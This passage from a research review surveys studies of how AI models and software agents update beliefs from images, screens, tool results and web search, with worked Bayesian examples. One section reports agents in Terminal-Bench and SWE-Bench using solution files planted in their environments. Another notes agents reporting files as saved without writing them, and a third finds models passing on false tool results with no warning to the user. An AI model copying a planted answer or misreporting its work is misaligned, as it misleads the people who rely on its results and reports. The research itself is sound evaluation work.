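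Prompting without the block gave no reliable gain, which is hard to reconcile with the near-complete recovery Shi and colleagues got from a user's request. Lyu and colleagues added the reminder "Let me check this condition against the image" after the planted sentence, which raised recovery on photographs by 2 to 15 points in all ten models. On charts, however, it lowered Qwen3.6-35B's recovery by 14.5 points, and when the planted sentence was true, that model kept only 80 percent of its correct answers.

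Training worked better. The same researchers fine-tuned two models on examples in which the reasoning starts with a false sentence, checks it against the image and corrects it. They also trained a control version of each model on the same questions with true sentences. On new questions, InternVL3.5-8B recovered 88 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for its control and 61 percent before training. MiMo-VL-7B recovered 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for its control and 70 percent before training. The improvement carried over to false sentences that began with "Looking at the image", which were not in the training examples. But these errors were also planted and of the same general kind, and the researchers did not test whether the models became better at catching their own mistakes.

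## Software agents: screens, tool results and unexpected findings

Each click or command a software agent issues changes what it sees next, so it often cannot look at the same screen again, as a model can with a photograph it has misread. The agent therefore has to keep an estimate of the state of the program or website it is working in and revise it after every step.

### Belief, action and observation

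Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, describe the ideal calculation, a Bayes filter. The agent's belief is a probability for each state the program might be in. The agent chooses an action, predicts how it will change the state, and uses Bayes' rule to correct the prediction when the next observation arrives. The corrected belief is the prior for the next step.

If there are only two possible states, A and B, and the action doesn't change which of them is true, the agent applies the same log-odds rule as for the banana. At every step, it adds the observation's evidence to the old log-odds.

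Suppose an agent learned in training that an online service accepts a certain command, but the service has since dropped it. The agent's prior log-odds that the command has been dropped are −6, or about 400 to 1 against. It sends the command and the request fails. Requests sometimes fail for other reasons, so a failure is only about seven times as likely if the command has been dropped as if it hasn't, which adds 2 to the log-odds. The table compares an agent that uses all of this evidence with one that uses half.

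| Failed requests | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full evidence | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +6 | +8 |
| Half the evidence | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The agent revises its belief after four failures with the full evidence but needs seven with half of it, and until then it keeps relying on a command that no longer exists. The example assumes that the failures are independent. If one network outage caused all seven, they would count as roughly one observation, and neither agent should have revised its belief.

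The prediction step matters when an action is supposed to change the state. If clicking "Save" works 95 percent of the time, the log-odds that the file is still unsaved are −2.9 after the click, before the agent has seen the result. An error message that adds 5 to the log-odds raises them to +2.1, an 89 percent probability that the file is unsaved. An agent that predicts the result but never checks it will continue as if the file had been saved.

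The more probable state doesn't always determine the best action, because some mistakes cost more than others. If the agent acts as though A is true, its expected cost is P(B) times the cost of acting wrongly. If it holds back, its expected cost is P(A) times the cost of failing to act. Acting is therefore better when

P(A) / P(B) > cost of acting wrongly / cost of failing to act

Suppose the agent is deciding whether to delete all the code that uses the old command, and a mistaken deletion would be 100 times worse than leaving useless code in place. The log-odds must then exceed ln 100, or 4.6, before it deletes anything. The agent that uses the full evidence needs six failures to reach that threshold, and the other needs eleven. Until then, the agent should look again as long as another observation could change its decision and is likely to prevent enough harm to justify the effort. Reading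 the service's documentation would probably be more informative than another failed request.

### Do language models revise their beliefs enough?

Evidence on whether models update too little is mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that every language model it tested changed its probabilities by less than Bayes' rule requires, although larger models were more consistent with the rule. The shortfall may partly reflect the test, because it varied with how improbable the evidence sentences were. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B revised its beliefs by about the right amount early in a series of repeated games but too little later. This pattern would be a problem for agents on long tasks.

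*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found no such tendency to hold on to priors. The models chose batches of experiments, and the researchers inferred the models' beliefs from their written reasoning and choices. The first results seemed to overwrite most of the prior belief, so whether an agent holds on to its priors probably depends on the task.

An agent can also form the right estimate and still act badly. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three open models that navigated a small grid or shopped on a simulated website. The agents often kept repeating a pair of actions, even when their observations favoured a different action. The researchers trained probes to read the value of each possible action from the models' hidden states. In 34 to 58 percent of the grid situations, the probe identified the best move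 but the agent chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2 percent.

A probe can find information that the rest of the network doesn't use, as the earlier tests with grey pictures suggested. But steering hidden states according to these values raised one model's average shopping reward from 0.36 to 0.45, where 1 is a perfect purchase, so at least some of what the probe found could improve the agent's choices.

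### Page text that contradicts the screen

Zhang and colleagues' study of graphical interfaces shows how a mistaken belief can begin with the observation itself. Their benchmark has 735 questions about the state of web, mobile and desktop interfaces, such as which label a button has. For 120 of the web questions, they changed one entry in the software-generated text description of the page and left the screenshot unchanged.

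Seven models answered 85 to 93 percent of these questions correctly from the screenshot alone. When they also received the altered text, they followed it on 30 to 75 percent of the questions they had previously answered correctly. GPT-5.4 followed it on 51 percent. Two people who saw the same kind of material followed the altered text 3 percent of the time.

The researchers also found 225 naturally occurring mismatches between text and screen on 38 live websites. When the text described an item differently from its visible label, four open models rarely followed the text. But when the text was an outdated copy of a changing value, such as the time or a share price, the same models followed the text on 38 to 88 percent of questions. The exact rates are uncertain because they come from only 42 questions on 11 sites.

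Agents can reasonably rely on the text to some extent, because a correct text copy is easier to read than small print in a screenshot. But when a value changes every few seconds, they should give more weight to the more recent source, which requires knowing when the software captured the text and the screenshot.

The conflict here is between two inputs, but training can affect which one a model follows. OS-Atlas, a model trained to operate interfaces through lists of their elements, followed the text over the visible type of control in 60 percent of mobile conflicts and 98 percent of desktop ones, although it could recognise the icons. How a model has to specify its action also matters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed false text 11 percent of the time when it had to give the screen coordinates of its click, and 98 percent of the time when it had to name the element by its label.

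But coordinates did not solve the problem. When the researchers added to the text an element that was not on the screen, the same model still clicked the location given in the text 84 percent of the time.

### Solutions that agents find and leave alone

An agent can also ignore a clear observation. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the environments of three agent benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench (software repairs), the solution was a file in the working directory. In AppWorld, where agents manage everyday apps, agents could get it through an extra command documented as returning the complete solution.

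The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agents saw the solution and the percentage in which they used it. The ranges cover three models. An agent "used" the solution if it issued a command referring to it, even just to open the file.

| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81 | 37–50 |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98 | 6–17 |
| AppWorld | over 90 | under 7 |

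Both columns show percentages of all runs. In Terminal-Bench runs where the agent saw the solution, it used it about 46 to 63 percent of the time, depending on the model, and two of the three models used it more than half the time. The gap between seeing and using is much wider in AppWorld, where OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b saw the command in 97.5 percent of all runs and used it in 0.5 percent.

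An agent might notice a planted solution and choose not to use it. The user asked it to do a task rather than copy an answer, and a file called "solution" in a test could look like a leak or a trap. Developers may also want agents to avoid such shortcuts. If this explained the results, a low rate of use would be a sign of good behaviour.

Engländer and colleagues tested this explanation on runs where agents saw the solution but did not use it, by having another model classify the reasoning the agents wrote after seeing it. They found no runs in which the agent rejected the solution as suspicious, and at most 5 percent in which it preferred its own approach. In most runs, the agent either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it and moved on. However, written reasoning is incomplete, so an agent trained to avoid shortcuts might do so without giving a reason.

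Other Terminal-Bench results also count against the explanation that agents left the solution unused out of restraint. The agents' standard prompt included an instruction to investigate every file they discovered, so leaving the solution file unopened went against their instructions. Putting the solution in an ordinary README file, which agents often read, did not change how often gpt-oss-120b used it. That model's use of the solution rose from 37 to 53 percent when it was asked to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant. When explicitly instructed to run the solution file, it did so in 95 percent of runs.

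In AppWorld, restraint is harder to rule out as an explanation. The agent may have noticed the planted answer but chosen not to use it, because the user had asked it to work through the apps. A fairer test of inattention would plant useful information that isn't the answer, such as a note that a program has moved.

The researchers suggest that agents learn from examples in which tool outputs nearly always fit the plan, so they look for what they expect and overlook the rest. This resembles prior override, but the expectation is about which observations matter rather than which answer is true. Giving the agents a dedicated file-editing tool raised their overall success in SWE-Bench but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. In Terminal-Bench, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its use of the solution from 11 to 37 percent of runs. Three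 attempts to train agents to follow up on discoveries failed.

### When the world has changed since training

Events after a model's training data ends are a natural test of memory against observation, because the model's expectation was once correct. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models with web search on recent deaths and departures from office. One type of question asked about the change directly, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare was alive. The other asked for recommendations that the change affected, such as veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book.

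To confirm that a model expected the old state of affairs, the study kept a question only if the model recommended the affected person every time with search turned off. With search on, models at high reasoning effort answered at least 96.5 percent of the direct questions about deaths correctly in nearly all conditions. Accuracy on recommendations was typically 27.5 percentage points lower, and 40.5 points lower at low effort. The gap was smaller for people who had left office, perhaps because models expect officeholders to change.

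Most of these failures happened before the model received any conflicting evidence. In 13 of 15 conditions, over three quarters of the errors about deaths occurred because the agent never checked whether the person was alive. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 did not search for 23 percent of these requests, although it was nearly as accurate as other models when it searched as often as they did.

The decision rule explains why a confident agent should still check. Suppose there is only a 2 percent chance that a candidate has died since training, but recommending a dead person is 100 times as bad for the user as running a search. Skipping the search is then, on average, twice as bad as running it, so the agent should search.

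An agent may ignore what its search returns, but the models tested in *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) mostly used the new information. The paper collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training. Seven model configurations, given the same ten search results for each question, answered 86 to 95 percent of open questions correctly. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 23 percent.

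Answers were outdated 6.4 percent of the time when the agent relied only on search result extracts, compared with 1.3 percent when it opened and cited a page. In one case, Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive five months after someone else had taken over. It had searched once, opened none of the 18 results and cited an old article on PayPal's own site. The evidence it found was outdated, so the error may not have come from memory.

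Agents may skip pages more often on some kinds of question than others, so the comparison alone doesn't show that reading fewer pages causes errors. Walters and colleagues therefore put the relevant page directly into the prompt. On 50 claims about sport, Gemma-4-31B accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page and never when it received the page in the prompt. The smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 16 of 49 when it had to find the page and 8 of 49 when it received it.

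A logit lens analysis also compared the support for a footballer's old and new clubs. In failed cases, the new club led in some of Qwen3-8B's later layers, but the old one overtook it near the end. The prompt included a false statement that the player was still at the old club, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that statement from the effect of memory.

### Faulty tools

An agent that weighs its evidence correctly can still fail if a tool gives it false evidence. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source applications that let agents operate graphical interfaces. Of these failures, 88 began with evidence that did not match the live screen. One application always gave the model a display size of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, whatever the real size, so the agent's clicks could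 miss.

Another 61 failures began when the software reported the result of an action. For example, one tool reported a successful key press before the operating system had updated the screen. An agent that relies on such a report is making a reasonable inference from a bad measurement, so a weaker prior would not help.

However, not all 88 cases are faults of this kind. The category also includes agents that reported a file as saved without writing it, or tried to tap item 70 on a screen with only 66 items. The model may have made those errors, and the software may only have failed to check for them. The counts come largely from bug reports and searches for similar bugs, so they don't show how often each failure occurs in use.

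Judging an agent fairly requires considering the information available to it. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this by calling an action a hallucination only if the agent preferred it to one that was clearly better given that information. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) separates misreading the screen from planning errors, such as assuming that a failed action succeeded. Both were common when GPT-5.4-mini worked on desktop tasks, and many tasks involved more than one kind of failure.

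### Believing every observation

An agent that always trusted its tools would avoid prior override but would repeat every false result. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) asked small open models 542 factual questions without a tool, then repeated each question with a correct or incorrect tool result. Four instruction-trained models followed a correct tool result 86 to 93 percent of the time when their own answer had been wrong. When their own answer had been right and the tool result was wrong, they kept their answer only 7 to 17 percent of the time.

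Following the tool may still be a good policy overall. Suppose a tool is right 95 percent of the time, a model's memory is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The tool alone is right on 0.95 × 0.40 = 38 percent of questions, and the memory alone is right on 0.05 × 0.60 = 3 percent. Following the tool therefore gives the right answer in about 93 percent of the cases where only one of them is right. A test in which half of the tool results are false penalises this policy, much as a test with only purple bananas penalises a model for sensibly expecting yellow ones.

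Following the tool whenever it disagrees with the model becomes a worse policy as the model's own answers improve. If the model is right 93 percent of the time without the tool, following the tool is correct in only about 59 percent of such conflicts. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini could solve 93 percent of a set of arithmetic problems unaided. When they altered the output of its code, the model adopted the false number on 49 percent of the problems it could solve unaided.

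The tests covered 14 models and three kinds of tool. The table gives the average percentage of cases in which the models adopted a plausible falsehood, first across all items and then across only the items they had answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | All items | Items answered correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68 | 56 |
| Another model's summary | 40 | 27 |
| Code execution | 36 | 34 |

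Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted about half of the plausible false search results. When the search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the 14 models still adopted it in 13 percent of cases. General trust in tools does not justify accepting errors this obvious.

Of the runs in which two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false calculation, 88 to 96 percent mentioned a conflict in their reasoning and 64 to 73 percent mentioned the correct value. Across the search and code tests, only 4 percent of answers containing adopted falsehoods included a warning to the user. As in the grid and shopping tasks, an agent can have the information it needs and still produce the wrong output.

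Irrelevant search results can also do harm. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed from a search index every document that supported the right answer, and every agent then did worse than with no search. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that agents trained to search often stop after one or two queries once they find a possible answer in a repeated claim. The repetitions may be copies of a single source.

The results in this section show models trusting memory too much in some cases and tools too much in others. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that models can favor either one, depending on conditions. A general instruction to trust observations more would therefore correct some errors and cause others.

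### Design measures and how well they work

Phukan et al. and Varlamov et al. built their tests by first asking each question without the tool. A developer could do the same to find cases where an agent's expectations are strong and outdated. The benefit of comparing tool results with memory while an agent is working is less clear. When Yang et al. told six models to make this comparison, adoption of false search results fell from 75 to 68 percent, but accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94 to 91 percent.

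Stronger evidence supports checking an important state through an independent channel. Before each click, Zhang and colleagues' method crops the chosen element from the screenshot and asks the model whether the crop shows the intended target. If it doesn't, the method searches the other elements on the screen for the target. On simple browser tasks with falsified text, this reduced the error rates of four open models from 96–100 percent to 56–75 percent and required about two extra queries per action. A version that only refused doubtful clicks stopped many wrong actions but did not increase the number of tasks completed.

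When answering questions, GPT-5.4 abandoned 51 percent of its correct readings in favor of false text, but only 5 percent when instructed to trust the screenshot. A similar instruction did not work for clicks. Open models that had to choose an element by its number in the text list still followed the false text more than 90 percent of the time.

The second channel must also be independent of the first. Yang and colleagues told models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. This reduced adoption of false calculations from 40 to 30 percent, but adoption of false search results only fell from 75 to 70 percent. The experiment assigned one false answer to each search question, so a repeat search could return the same false answer. Dates on web pages can also mislead. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that a page may contain material added long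 after its stated publication date, so the paper's system judges the page's age from the text instead.

Verifying the result after each action would address failures such as the unsaved file. Shao and colleagues recommend this and built a program that searches an application's code for missing checks, including this one. In 20 other applications, the program found 86 of 112 known defects and raised 64 false alarms. They did not test how many failures adding the checks would prevent.

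Jin and colleagues trained agents to describe the screen before acting and to reflect on each action afterwards. The training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at locating elements in professional software from 23 to 31 percent. Locating an element in a single screenshot doesn't require checking the result of an action, so this gain is not evidence that the agents became better at noticing failed clicks.

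Chattopadhayay and Halder tested a more complete remedy. Their system calculates the probability of each possible state outside the language model and gives the model only those probabilities, without the history of actions and observations. This improved results and calibration on a small decision puzzle and a simulated attack on a computer network. But the calculation requires knowing how each action changes the state and how likely each observation is in every state. The researchers had this information for both tasks, while a developer whose agent works on ordinary websites would usually have to estimate it.
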